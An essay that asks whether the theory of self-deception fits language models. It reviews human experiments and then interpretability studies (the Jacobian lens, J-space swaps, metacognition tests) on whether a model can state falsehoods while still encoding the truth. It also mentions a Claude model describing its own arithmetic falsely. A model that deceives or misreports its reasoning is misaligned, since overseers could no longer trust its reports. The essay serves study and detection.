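# Where the self-deception analogy breaks down for neural networks, and what interpretability can still detect

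## What the theory of self-deception claims, and what a network would need for it to apply

Self-deception means coming to believe or profess something false because of a motive, despite having the truth or being able to get it. Standard examples are a husband who trusts his wife when her affair is obvious to his friends, and a parent who refuses to see that their child is taking drugs. Philosophers have long argued over whether the idea makes sense. In 1976, the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that self-deception might exist because people who deceive themselves are better at deceiving others.

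Trivers was writing about humans and other animals. But his idea that a speaker can sincerely state a falsehood while the truth is stored elsewhere in the same brain also fits a worry about large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model might state something false while the numbers inside it still encode the truth. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, can read those numbers directly, and far more completely than anyone can read a brain. They will find the truth there only if the model still encodes it, and theorists disagree about whether human self-deceivers retain the truth.

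### Why hiding a truth from oneself might pay

Trivers stated the theory of self-deception in one sentence of his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. He argued that because deceit is basic to animal communication, natural selection favours animals that can spot it. Once others are good at spotting deceit, a deceiver who is aware of their own deceit is at a disadvantage, because the awareness shows. Selection should therefore favour some self-deception, "rendering some facts and motives unconscious so as not to betray" the deception under way. The psychologist Steven Pinker quotes the sentence admiringly in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception* (2011) and calls the theory powerful, though he thinks psychologists apply it too freely.

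To detect a lie, a listener can watch the speaker's eyes, listen to the voice and, if close enough, feel the palms for sweat. Trivers points out in *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception* that none of this helps if the speaker does not know that the statement is false. Mental effort seems to account for much of what gives liars away. According to Scientific American's *Lies We Tell Ourselves*, people who tell unrehearsed lies have to think too hard, so they blink, fidget and gesture less, pause longer and speak at a higher pitch.

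Trivers also depicts an organism that stores true and false information at the same time, with the true information in the unconscious mind and the false in the conscious mind. An onlooker encounters the conscious mind first and finds the truth only later, if at all. This arrangement makes sense only with an audience. Trivers sees little hope of explaining why a solitary animal would misrepresent the world to itself, although he allows that an optimistic view of the future might have some benefit of its own.

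His most vivid example is his own stealing. He reports that for at least forty years he has pocketed other people's pens, matches and lighters without noticing, and that he once took a Jamaican school principal's keys off the desk between them. A thief who is unaware of stealing can show real surprise when someone challenges him. This anecdote is not a test of the theory. He says the habit also works against him, because he steals the chalk he needs for his own lectures.

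Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) developed the foreword's idea at length in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*. They keep the original advantage, that a self-deceiver gives off fewer cues of conscious deceit, and add two more. Self-deception removes the mental load of lying, since a sincere speaker doesn't have to keep track of both the truth and a lie. It can also reduce the punishment if the deception is discovered, presumably because people forgive an honest mistake more readily than a lie. Self-deceivers who overrate themselves also benefit because they show more confidence than the facts warrant, and other people respond to confidence.

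All of these benefits come from how other people react, a point Pinker insists on. He accepts the theory where there is someone else to fool, but rejects its extension to private optimism or self-motivation. He argues that an organism that needs to be bolder should change its rule for acting and keep its information accurate.

### One representation or two

In ordinary deception, one person knows the truth and gets another to believe something false. If self-deception works the same way, one person plays both roles, which raises two old puzzles that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) calls the static and dynamic paradoxes. The static paradox concerns the resulting state of mind, since the self-deceiver believes a claim is false, as deceiver, and believes it is true, as deceived. The dynamic paradox concerns the process, since a trick works on a victim who does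 not see it coming, but a self-deceiver planned the trick.

One solution is to divide the mind. Some philosophers posit a deceiving part with beliefs and intentions of its own, almost a second agent. Donald Davidson required only a boundary between the conflicting attitudes. Others spread the deception over time, so that the person never holds both beliefs at once. In one example, an official destroys the records of her crime and plants false ones, knowing that she will probably forget having done so. When investigators arrive a year later, she reads her own forgeries and sincerely believes that she is innocent. Von Hippel and Trivers divide the mind along lines that psychologists already study, between conscious and unconscious memories, conscious and unconscious attitudes, and automatic and controlled processes.

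On Pinker's two-representation account, self-deception requires an accurate and a systematically inaccurate representation of the same matter, and the part of the mind with the accurate one must control what information the other part gets. Without the accurate representation, he argues, there is only error. If someone sets an inaccurate thermostat high to get the right temperature, the thermostat is faulty, and it would be gratuitous to describe it as deceiving itself. Discussing an experiment on people's inflated images of their own looks, he also asks whether there is any evidence that the brain registers the less flattering truth or actively suppresses it. In his view, the accurate representation keeps the whole person in touch with reality while the inflated one influences other people.

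On the biased-processing account, self-deception is a skew in how a person seeks, weighs and remembers evidence, and it need not leave an accurate representation anywhere. Von Hippel and Trivers count such cases as self-deception too. The psychologist Albert Bandura objected in *Self-deception* (2011) that their evidence of biased searching and interpretation does not remove the paradox that nobody can believe something they know to be false. He reserves "self-deception" for acting to stay uninformed about unwanted facts, and calls selective and misinforming treatment of the facts "self-bias".

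The quarrel matters more because the best evidence for Trivers's theory does not come from people with a hidden truth. In an experiment that Scientific American's *Living a Lie* describes as part of the first research to support the theory, Trivers, von Hippel and colleagues asked 306 people online to write a persuasive speech about a fictional man named Mark, with a bonus based on how persuasive it was. They told some participants to make Mark likable, others to make him unlikable, and the rest to convey whatever impression they formed. Everyone could watch a series of short videos about Mark and stop at any break. For some viewers, the series began with Mark recycling and returning a wallet, and his behavior got worse until he was catcalling and punching a friend. Others got the reverse order.

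Participants with a reason to praise Mark stopped watching sooner when the flattering videos came first. They came to think better of him, and other participants rated their essays as more convincing. Participants with a reason to criticise him showed a complementary pattern. These results matched the sequence Trivers predicted, in which biased search leads to self-persuasion and then to success in persuading others. Yet viewers who stopped before the punch had no memory of it to suppress. A perfect record of their brains would have contained the favourable opinion of Mark and, at most, some trace of why they stopped watching. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who took no part in the research, thinks the concept of self-deception is misleading for a related reason, since in such cases no part of the person deliberately fools another part.

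The philosopher Alfred Mele had already made a general case for doing without the second representation. Ordinary self-deception, argues Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, rarely resembles one person lying to another. He offers four conditions that together suffice for it:

1. The person acquires a false belief.
2. The person treats the relevant evidence in a way that a motive has biased.
3. The biased treatment causes the belief in a normal way.
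4. The evidence in the person's possession supports the opposite belief better.

Nothing on the list requires the person ever to have believed the truth or intended any deception. In Mele's example, a journal rejects a paper by Don, an academic. Don hopes the rejection was a mistake, reads the referees' comments in that light and decides the referees missed a crucial point. Weeks later, in a calmer mood, he sees that they were right. He did not need to know this at any time in between to count as self-deceived.

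Mele relies here on a study by the psychologist Ziva Kunda. She gave 75 women and 86 men an article that linked caffeine to a breast disease in women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the link less convincing than women who consumed little, while consumption made much less difference among the men. When Kunda described the danger as modest, the gap between the two groups of women disappeared. A threatened reader may look harder for flaws in an article, or read it less carefully. Either would produce the result without the reader first accepting the bad news and then suppressing it.

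One reply to this is that if people steer away from threatening evidence, they must somehow register that it is threatening. In *Flavors of self-deception*, Sackeim and Gur (1997) doubt that an account without a contradictory belief can explain how anyone stops processing such information without recognising it as a threat. Mele's answer is that a suspicion is enough. Evidence of an affair can be painful to a husband who has never concluded that there is one, and the pain is enough to turn his attention elsewhere. This seems right as far as it goes, but it concedes that something in the person responds to the unwelcome possibility. Mele later added conditions to his list, including that the self-deceiver consciously believes there is a significant chance that the favoured belief is false. A self-deceiver may therefore doubt the favoured belief without believing that it is false.

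Mele also uses Trivers's own reasoning to argue against the two-representation account. The evolutionary benefit comes from not consciously believing the truth. An unconscious belief in the truth adds nothing to that benefit, and it might even produce the telltale sweating that self-deception is supposed to prevent. If selection favours subtle deceivers, a mind that never forms the true belief should do better than one that forms it and hides it. Pinker points out, however, that a person who has lost the truth altogether can no longer act on it. Losing the truth therefore makes the deception safer but makes other tasks harder, and whether it is a net benefit depends on how often the person needs the truth elsewhere and how well the audience can detect signs that the person still holds it.

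### The voice-recognition experiments

Before Pinker wrote, the psychologists Gur and Sackeim (1979) had tried to detect the second representation in the laboratory. In *Self-deception*, they set four criteria: a self-deceiver must hold two contradictory beliefs, hold them at the same time, be unaware of one of them, and have a motive for being unaware of it. They tested whether people recognise recordings of their own voice, which many find surprisingly hard.

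The subjects listened to recorded voices and pressed a button to say whether each was their own. Meanwhile, the experimenters recalled on the radio programme Radiolab (2014), they measured the subjects' sweating, heart rate and blood pressure. The important measure was the galvanic skin response, a change in the skin's electrical conductance that comes with slight sweating and jumps when people hear their own voice. The design therefore gives two measures of whether subjects recognised a voice as their own, their report and their skin response.

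In the first experiment, with 60 undergraduates, subjects' physiological responses fitted the correct identification even when they misidentified a voice, and further measures indicated that they did not know they had made a mistake. A second experiment, with another 60 undergraduates, tested whether such mistakes were motivated. Gur and Sackeim first had some students experience failure and others success. The students who had failed more often denied their own voice, while those who had succeeded more often claimed other people's voices as their own.

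Trivers takes the results as support for his theory, but he adds details that complicate the pattern. When asked afterwards, almost all of the subjects who had denied their own voice denied having done so, whereas half of those who had claimed other people's voices realised their mistake. The deniers also had the strongest skin responses to every voice. A few subjects made both kinds of mistake, and their skin responses were sometimes wrong too.

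A skin response does not by itself establish a belief. Mele accepts that the skin reacts to something, but he suggests that the threshold for a bodily reaction to one's own voice may be lower than the threshold for believing, even unconsciously, that the voice is one's own. The subject would then react to the voice without believing it was their own, and would hold only the false belief.

A control experiment raised a second problem. *Voice recognition and self-deception* (Gibbins and Douglas, 1985) reports almost exactly the same mismatch between what people say and how their skin responds when the target voice is someone else's. Mele describes the voices in these studies as those of acquaintances. If so, the skin response may reflect familiarity, and a person can believe without contradiction that a voice is familiar and that it is not their own. Gibbins and Douglas also offer other explanations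 for the effects of success and failure. Those effects do suggest that self-esteem influences what people say about voices, but they cannot show what the skin response means.

In their published comment on Mele's article, Sackeim and Gur complain that his standard seems to admit only a person's own report as evidence of belief. People cannot, by definition, report their unconscious beliefs, so no experiment could ever find one by that standard. The two point to decades of lie-detection research that relies on bodily measures. Mele answers that he objects only to the inference from these particular tests, not to physiological evidence in principle. His argument is stronger because the familiar-voice result shows that the bodily response does not distinguish a person's own voice from other voices they know. The response is therefore poor evidence of a belief about whether the voice is their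 own.

Mario Heilmann, another commentator on Mele's article, observed that seventeen years of searching had turned up no phenomenon that compellingly met the requirement of two contradictory beliefs, though he still thought it quite likely that such cases exist. Mele calls them possible but says he has seen no convincing example. The human evidence therefore solidly supports biased processing, but neither proves nor rules out the two-representation account.

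### What to look for in a network

Researchers can measure what happens inside a language model much better than a skin electrode can measure what happens inside a person. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. It processes the text through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token position also has a running activation called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it, and the model computes its prediction for the next token from the stream's final values. Researchers who have the model's files can record all of these numbers while the model generates its answer.

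A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property, such as whether the model treats a statement as true. If a probe classifies a statement as false while the model writes that it is true, the researchers are in much the same position as Gur and Sackeim with a subject who denies her own voice, because the report and the internal measurement disagree. Mele's objection also applies. The probe may have picked up something that usually accompanies truth, as familiarity usually accompanies one's own voice, and even a signal that tracks the truth may not be one the model uses as a belief.

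The model's motives, if the word applies, must come from training. Developers first train a model to predict text. In post-training, they use example answers and scores for the model's own answers to give it the character of a helpful assistant. Training most closely resembles Trivers's account at this stage, because people or automatic graders act as an audience, judging what the model writes, and the training adjusts the network accordingly.

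For the theory of self-deception to apply in its full, two-representation form, a network would need three parts.

The most basic requirement is a divide between content that the model can report and content that it cannot. Unreported content alone is not enough, because a network, like a pocket calculator, computes many things that never appear in its output. The model must be able to state the false content but not the accurate content, and the accurate content must be of a kind that the model could otherwise have stated.

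Self-deception also requires something that maintains the divide, and a motive for maintaining it. In Trivers's theory, truths stay unconscious because the deceiver would be worse off if they showed. The counterpart in a network would be a mechanism that keeps a truth out of the model's statements because training rewarded leaving it out. A model that fails to report a fact because it never learned to put that fact into words lacks an ability, and Pinker's remark about thermostats applies to it. Sackeim and Gur's question applies to the blocking mechanism, which needs some signal to identify the truths it blocks.

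The last part is a retained truth, meaning an accurate representation that remains in the network while the model outputs something else. A probe can find a hidden truth only if this part is present, but the biased-processing account does not require it. A network could have the motive, in the sense that training rewarded a convenient falsehood, and could have come to represent the matter falsely throughout, like the viewer who liked Mark and never saw the punch. A probe for the truth would then find the same falsehood in the network's activations that appears in its output.

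## The divide between what a model can report and what it cannot

A probe can find information in a network's activations whether or not the model can put it into words. To look for a divide between reportable and unreportable content, researchers need a method that identifies what the model could say, even if it never says it. Anthropic, which develops Claude, published such a method in July 2026. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) use it to argue that a small part of a model's internal content is available for report and flexible reasoning, while a much larger part shapes the output without being available for either. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness, but readers can judge the experiments without accepting that theory.

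### How the Jacobian lens works

The method, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, gives every token in the model's vocabulary its own direction in the space of activations. Pushing an activation a little way along a token's direction makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later in the text. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the model on a passage of text, and choose a layer and a token position.
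2. Work out how a very small change to the activation there would change the final layer's activation, both at the same position and at every later one. The matrix that records these effects is called a Jacobian.
3. Do the same for other positions and other passages, and average the matrices. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like that used in the model's initial training.
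4. Take the activation to be read, multiply it by the averaged matrix, and multiply the result by the model's output matrix, which turns a final-layer activation into a score for each token.
5. Rank the tokens by score.

In symbols, the averaged Jacobian for layer $\ell$ is

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

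Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the residual stream at the last layer and the same or a later position $t'$, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average. The readout is

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

where $W_U$ is the output matrix, "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before its output step, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

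The lens indicates what a model can report because it averages an activation's effects over a thousand unrelated passages. In a single passage, an activation may make a word more likely for reasons specific to that passage. Averaging mostly cancels out such effects, leaving the words that the activation makes the model more likely to say in general.

In his part of the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, explains why later positions matter. When a model reads "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it retrieves "basketball" and "Chicago" at the word "Jordan", before the sentence calls for either. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word, but it could easily come up later.

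Two older methods also translate intermediate activations into words. The logit lens applies the output matrix directly, as if $J_\ell$ changed nothing. It works well in late layers but produces mostly noise in early ones. The tuned lens learns a map that predicts the model's final output, so it tends to skip the intermediate steps. On one prompt, the answer was "red" and an intermediate step was the planet Mars. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the layers onwards, while the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red".

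### The J-space

The vocabulary contains more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so almost any activation could be built from enough J-lens directions. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that can be built by adding together a small number of J-lens directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. Geometrically, each choice of 25 directions defines a cone, and the J-space is the union of these cones. The same neurons also carry everything else, so the J-space is not a separate region of the network. For any activation, an algorithm looks for the nearest point in the J-space. That point is the activation's J-space component, and subtracting it from the activation leaves the remainder.

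The figure of 25 is roughly the number of directions beyond which adding another improved the match to a typical activation no more than adding a random one did. This applies only to a middle band of layers, from roughly 38% to 92% of the way through the model. Earlier layers have almost no recognisable J-space content, and in the last few layers the readout becomes a prediction of the next token. Even in the middle band, the J-space component accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations across inputs.

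The lens's top 25 directions represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read long lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read ranked in the top 25 at any one time, even counting every layer in the band. When it read a list of animals, nearly all the animals on the list appeared by the time it had read the first few, including ones it had not yet read. Together, the directions seemed to represent the category.

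### Where the model's reports come from

In the simplest experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it in one word. In one run, "Soccer" stood out in the lens just before the model gave it as its answer. That result alone could mean that the J-space only mirrors a decision made elsewhere in the network. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this possibility to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

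The researchers tested this by editing the activation. They measured how far it pointed along the "Soccer" direction and along the "Rugby" direction, exchanged the two values, and left everything else unchanged. If $V$ is the matrix whose two columns are these directions, and $c$ is the pair of values for activation $h$, the edited activation is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two values. After the edit, the model answered "Rugby". Swaps across fourteen categories reliably moved the new item towards the top of the model's list of likely outputs.

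Another experiment involved content that the model was not about to mention. The researchers told the model that a thought might have been implanted in its activations and asked what it detected. As the model read the question, they added the "lightning" direction to its activations. The model reported lightning, and only at the point in its answer where it had to name the thought. Across many concepts, it named the injected one in most trials.

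As Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, these results follow partly from the method, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's words. The results also do not show whether the rest of a concept's representation could produce a report just as well.

The team built a representation of each concept without using the J-lens. They recorded the activation just before the model answered a request to talk about the concept, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a J-space component, made from 16 J-lens directions, and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variance.

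The team repeated the swap experiment with each part, scaling the edits to the same size. Swapping the J-space components brought the new item into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 88% for pure J-lens directions and 5% for the remainders.

Even that 5% appears to depend on the J-space. After a change to the remainder, later layers might recompute the concept and write it into the J-space, where it could influence the answer. The researchers blocked this route by clamping the concept's J-lens values, holding them at every layer and position to what they were in an unedited run. The remainder's effect then fell to zero in the swap experiment and almost to zero in the injection experiment.

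The clamping result is weaker evidence of a divide than it appears, because in the last layers a word's J-lens direction nearly coincides with the direction that sets the word's score in the output. Clamping it there would help keep the word out of the answer whatever route the concept had taken through the network. A better test would clamp one concept and measure the effect on a different word.

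### Unspoken steps in reasoning

Gurnee and colleagues ran such a test on questions that require an unspoken intermediate step. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the lens at middle layers. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

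Swapping the intermediate concept, "spider", took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, "8", which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has worked out the answer. If the first swap changed the answer directly, because the "spider" direction already contained some of the "8" direction, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The team then repeated the split for the intermediate concept in each of 90 prompts, representing the concept by averaging activations over prompts that implied it through different clues. The J-space component held roughly 10–15% of the variance. Swapping only that component changed the answer in 61% of trials, about the same as swapping the raw J-lens directions (60%). Swapping the remainder changed it in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the team clamped the intermediate concept.

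The objection about output scores applies less to this result, because the clamped concept differs from the word the model has to produce. The result also shows that the remainder matters more for reasoning than for direct report, even if most of the remainder's influence passes through the J-space.

The same J-space content can also serve several tasks. A single swap of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across sixteen kinds of question, though, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Failures were concentrated among concepts that were already weak in the lens, particularly number words. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

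### Saying French while writing Spanish

An experiment with language shows the divide most clearly. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish without naming the language, and set it four kinds of task: naming the language, answering a question that depended on the language, continuing the passage, and saying whether the passage switched language partway through. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space at the positions of the question.

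| Task | Answer without the swap | Answer with the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect an inserted French sentence | Yes | Yes |

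Across eight passages, the answers to the reporting and inference questions followed the swap in essentially every trial, while the model's output on the other two tasks hardly changed. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks, so its presence in the J-space does not show that the model is using it. When the model continues the passage, it must rely on some other representation of the language.

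Like the self-deceiver in Pinker's two-representation account, the edited model reports a falsehood while accurate information still guides its other behaviour. However, the researchers supplied the falsehood themselves, so the experiment shows that a network can be in this state but gives no reason to think that training would put it there.

Another experiment involved information normally absent from the lens. To continue text with a fixed line width, a model has to track how many characters a line contains so that it knows where to break it. Sonnet 4.5 did this well on one passage, although no number appeared in the lens. Swapping every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties did not change where the model broke the line.

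When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions and the model answered "46". The same swap now changed its answer to "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". Eleven passages gave the same overall pattern.

The line count comes closer than the Spanish case to what the theory of self-deception requires, because it arises without tampering. It guides the model's behaviour and is the kind of thing the model can state, yet the model doesn't mention it unprompted. When someone asks, though, the model states it immediately. Gurnee and colleagues have not identified what brings the count into the J-space, and nothing in the experiment suggests that anything was keeping it out.

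### What the model loses without the J-space

If the J-space supports reasoning in general, removing it should damage some abilities much more than others. At each token position, the researchers removed the activation's components along the ten most active J-lens directions. They kept the directions for words already among the model's ten most likely outputs, so that the removal would not simply stop it from giving its answer. They called the removal light, medium or heavy depending on how many layers it covered.

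On questions with an unspoken intermediate step, Sonnet 4.5 normally scored near the maximum. Under heavy removal, its accuracy dropped to near zero. On ordinary text, its next-token predictions changed much less. The researchers also compared fourteen tasks:

- Multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, judgments of grammatical acceptability, finding the odd one out and extracting answers from a passage were essentially unaffected, even by heavy removal.
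- Summarising, translating, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets, answering trivia questions and multi-step reasoning fell well below the level of an intact Haiku 4.5.
- School mathematics problems suffered much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Written steps can apparently do some of the work that the J-space would otherwise do.

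Gurnee and colleagues describe the surviving abilities as "automatic", but the label explains little by itself. They suggest that automatic processing in a model could be defined as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space, in which case it would survive by definition. They also say that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. The trivia result illustrates the difficulty, because they elsewhere give recalling a single fact as an example of automatic processing.

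A more selective experiment targeted attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. The team switched off the 1% of heads in the middle band that were best at passing on J-space content. This barely changed the model's ordinary text prediction. Its most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when the team switched off the same number of random heads. But the rate at which the model reported an injected concept fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the random heads caused no such loss.

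### A partial replication on another model

All of these results come from Anthropic's models, but Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose files are publicly available. They averaged over just 25 passages, which was reasonable because Gurnee and colleagues had found that even ten were enough for the J-lens to outperform the older lenses.

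Swapping J-lens directions had a weak but positive effect on what Qwen reported. The researchers had moderate success with an experiment in which the model is told to concentrate on a concept while copying an unrelated sentence. (When Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" was at the top of its lens readout.) Tests of intermediate concepts succeeded for prompts in several languages and prompts with typing errors, but failed for poetry and arithmetic. Nanda thinks these failures could be due to a weaker model or mistakes by his team.

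The results on multi-step questions were the hardest to interpret. Swapping the intermediate concept worked on Qwen, but swapping the answer always worked better. This would be expected if the intermediate swap worked only because the intermediate concept and the answer have related directions, as France and Paris might. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy and contained too many such pairs. He still finds the evidence from Claude convincing, partly because the intermediate swap worked better than the answer swap in Claude's relevant layers.

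Nanda concludes that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, and that the J-lens gives an approximate view of it. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce false positives, and thinks these errors matter more when researchers edit activations than when they only read them. He does not report repeating the experiments that split a concept into two parts and clamp one of them, so the evidence that most of a concept's representation cannot by itself reach the model's reports still comes only from Claude.

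### What the averaging selects

The average of many Jacobians need not resemble any one of them, so it is not obvious what the lens measures. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work this out. Take a direction $v$ of length one and consider the effect of a small push along it. Let $K$ be the Jacobian for one context $c$ and one distance $\tau$ between the position of the push and a later position. Averaging $K$ over distances gives $G_c$, and averaging $G_c$ over contexts gives the lens matrix $J$. The strength with which the lens responds to $v$ is then the product of three factors:

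$$\|Jv\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

- **Magnitude**, $a(v) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\|Kv\|$, is the average size of the effect.
- **Lag coherence**, $\rho_\tau(v) = \mathbb{E}_c\|G_c v\| \,/\, a(v)$, is 1 if the push has the same effect at every later position, and falls towards 0 if the effects cancel out.
- **Context coherence**, $\rho_c(v) = \|Jv\| \,/\, \mathbb{E}_c\|G_c v\|$, measures the same kind of agreement across different contexts.

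The equation follows from the definitions because the denominators cancel when the factors are multiplied. The lens therefore favours directions whose effects are large, steady from token to token and consistent across contexts. A document's topic probably has such effects, whereas a word's part of speech changes too quickly.

The direction for an individual token $q$ is a mixture of these favoured directions:

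$$j_q = \sum_i \sigma_i \langle u_i, w_q\rangle v_i$$

Each input direction $v_i$ gets more weight if the lens responds to it strongly (large $\sigma_i$) and if its effect on the final layer, $u_i$, aligns with the token's row in the output matrix, $w_q$.

None of the three factors depends on how much an activation varies along a direction. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction selected by the averaging can explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance. So the J-space could have a large influence on what the model says even though it accounts for a small share of the variance.

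The theory also implies that the lens has a blind spot. If a representation's effect reverses when the context contains a rule such as "today is opposite day", the averaging would suppress its direction, even if the model could report the content when asked. Gurnee and colleagues also note that the lens has directions only for single tokens, so it can represent "prompt injection" only as two separate words and may miss other concepts entirely. Content outside the J-space may therefore still be reportable. The line-count experiment is less vulnerable to this problem because the lens did pick up the numbers in the same passages once the question required them.

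Ostrow and colleagues tested their theory on small artificial tasks in which a model had to predict tokens produced by three hidden states. Each state moved around a ring and was only sometimes visible. The researchers varied how long a state persisted or how fast it moved, and used this to predict the order in which the lens would pick out the three states. Two-layer transformers mostly followed the predicted order, though the results were noisier when they varied context coherence. These experiments do not show which concepts in a large model have the favoured properties.

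### Evidence from a different method

An earlier study, which did not use the J-lens, found a limit on self-report. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted neurofeedback, a technique in which people see a score computed from their brain activity and learn to influence it. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on sentences describing moral or immoral behaviour.

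For each sentence, the researchers measured the model's activation along one chosen direction and labelled the sentence 1 if the value was above the median and 0 if it was below. They showed the model up to 256 labelled sentences and asked it to label a new one. To do this well, the model has to infer which aspect of its own activations the labels describe.

Llama 3.1 8B became more accurate with more examples, and it was most accurate for a direction that separated moral from immoral sentences. Among directions without such a clear meaning, it did better on those that accounted for more of the variation in its activations. For every direction, it did much worse than a simple classifier that read the activations directly, even though the activations contained the information.

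The researchers also asked models to shift their activations along a chosen direction. The shift was selective for the first 32 principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, but not for the 128th or 512th. From this they estimate that the space a model can control has between 32 and 128 dimensions, far fewer than its activations have. They give no equivalent estimate for what a model can report.

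The study by Ji-An and colleagues supports a divide less directly than the experiments on Claude. A model might label sentences correctly by noticing that some describe bad behaviour, without monitoring its own activations. It might also fail because it cannot guess from examples which direction the researchers have in mind. They concede that their method does not reveal abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes models' ability to examine their internal states as highly dependent on context, for reasons researchers do not yet fully understand.

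Ji-An and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using several internal mechanisms, including one for sums near 92. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described steps that did not match this computation. Its account was false even though the network contained the process it was asked about. But nothing suggests that training had rewarded the model for leaving that process out, so the false account may only reflect an inability to report it, like the fault in Pinker's thermostat.

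## Why this divide is not a conscious mind guarding itself from an unconscious one

A language model can use a fact, such as the length of a line, while that fact is missing from the J-space, the small part of its activations that feeds its reports. Pinker's two-representation account also requires that the part of the mind with the accurate representation control what the other part gets. In a model, processing outside the J-space would have to control what enters it and keep some things out because they are unwelcome.

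### What brings content into the J-space

One experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* bears on what enters the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same short passage after one of two questions. The first asked the model to predict the next word, which it cannot do well without registering properties of the text such as its tense. The second asked it to name one such property. Since the passage was identical, any difference in what the J-lens detected there had to come from the question.

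One passage led up to an adjective. When asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens anywhere in the passage. When asked for the next word's part of speech, it answered "adjective", and related words appeared in the lens at three positions. The same pattern held for the word "past" in a passage about past events, and for the names of four other properties: dialect, register, grammatical number and tone. When it only had to predict the next word, the model still continued a passage in British spelling with "colour", even though the dialect's name appeared in the lens at few or no positions.

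This looks like content that the task had not called for. If something were keeping the content out, it should have stayed out even when the question called for it, but it appeared in all six examples. Similarly, a reader who follows a novel without thinking "past tense" is not hiding the tense from herself. Whether the content appeared also depended on the question, which came from the researchers and not from the part of the network that had the information.

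That does not settle whether Pinker's condition holds, because Gurnee and colleagues have not found the mechanism of entry. They suggest that it resembles attention, but such a mechanism might still treat some contents differently from others. Nobody would expect a model to have a motive for concealing a verb's tense, so a better test would use a property that training had discouraged the model from naming. The test would ask the model about that property directly and check whether its name stayed out of the lens's output while the model went on using the property.

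Content can also drop out of the J-space when the subject changes. When a list switched from eight animals to colours, the first colour pushed most of the animals out of the lens's top words. In longer lists, with 20 words per category, each category disappeared within a few words of the next one starting, although individual words lasted much longer while the category stayed the same. A concept may therefore be absent from the J-space only because something else has displaced it.

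### Telling a model not to think of something

The closest thing to suppression in these experiments comes from instructions. The researchers had models copy a sentence unrelated to some concept. Depending on the prompt, they told the model to concentrate on the concept, to ignore it as irrelevant, or not to think about it, or they simply mentioned it. They then measured how often the concept ranked first in the lens readout during the copying.

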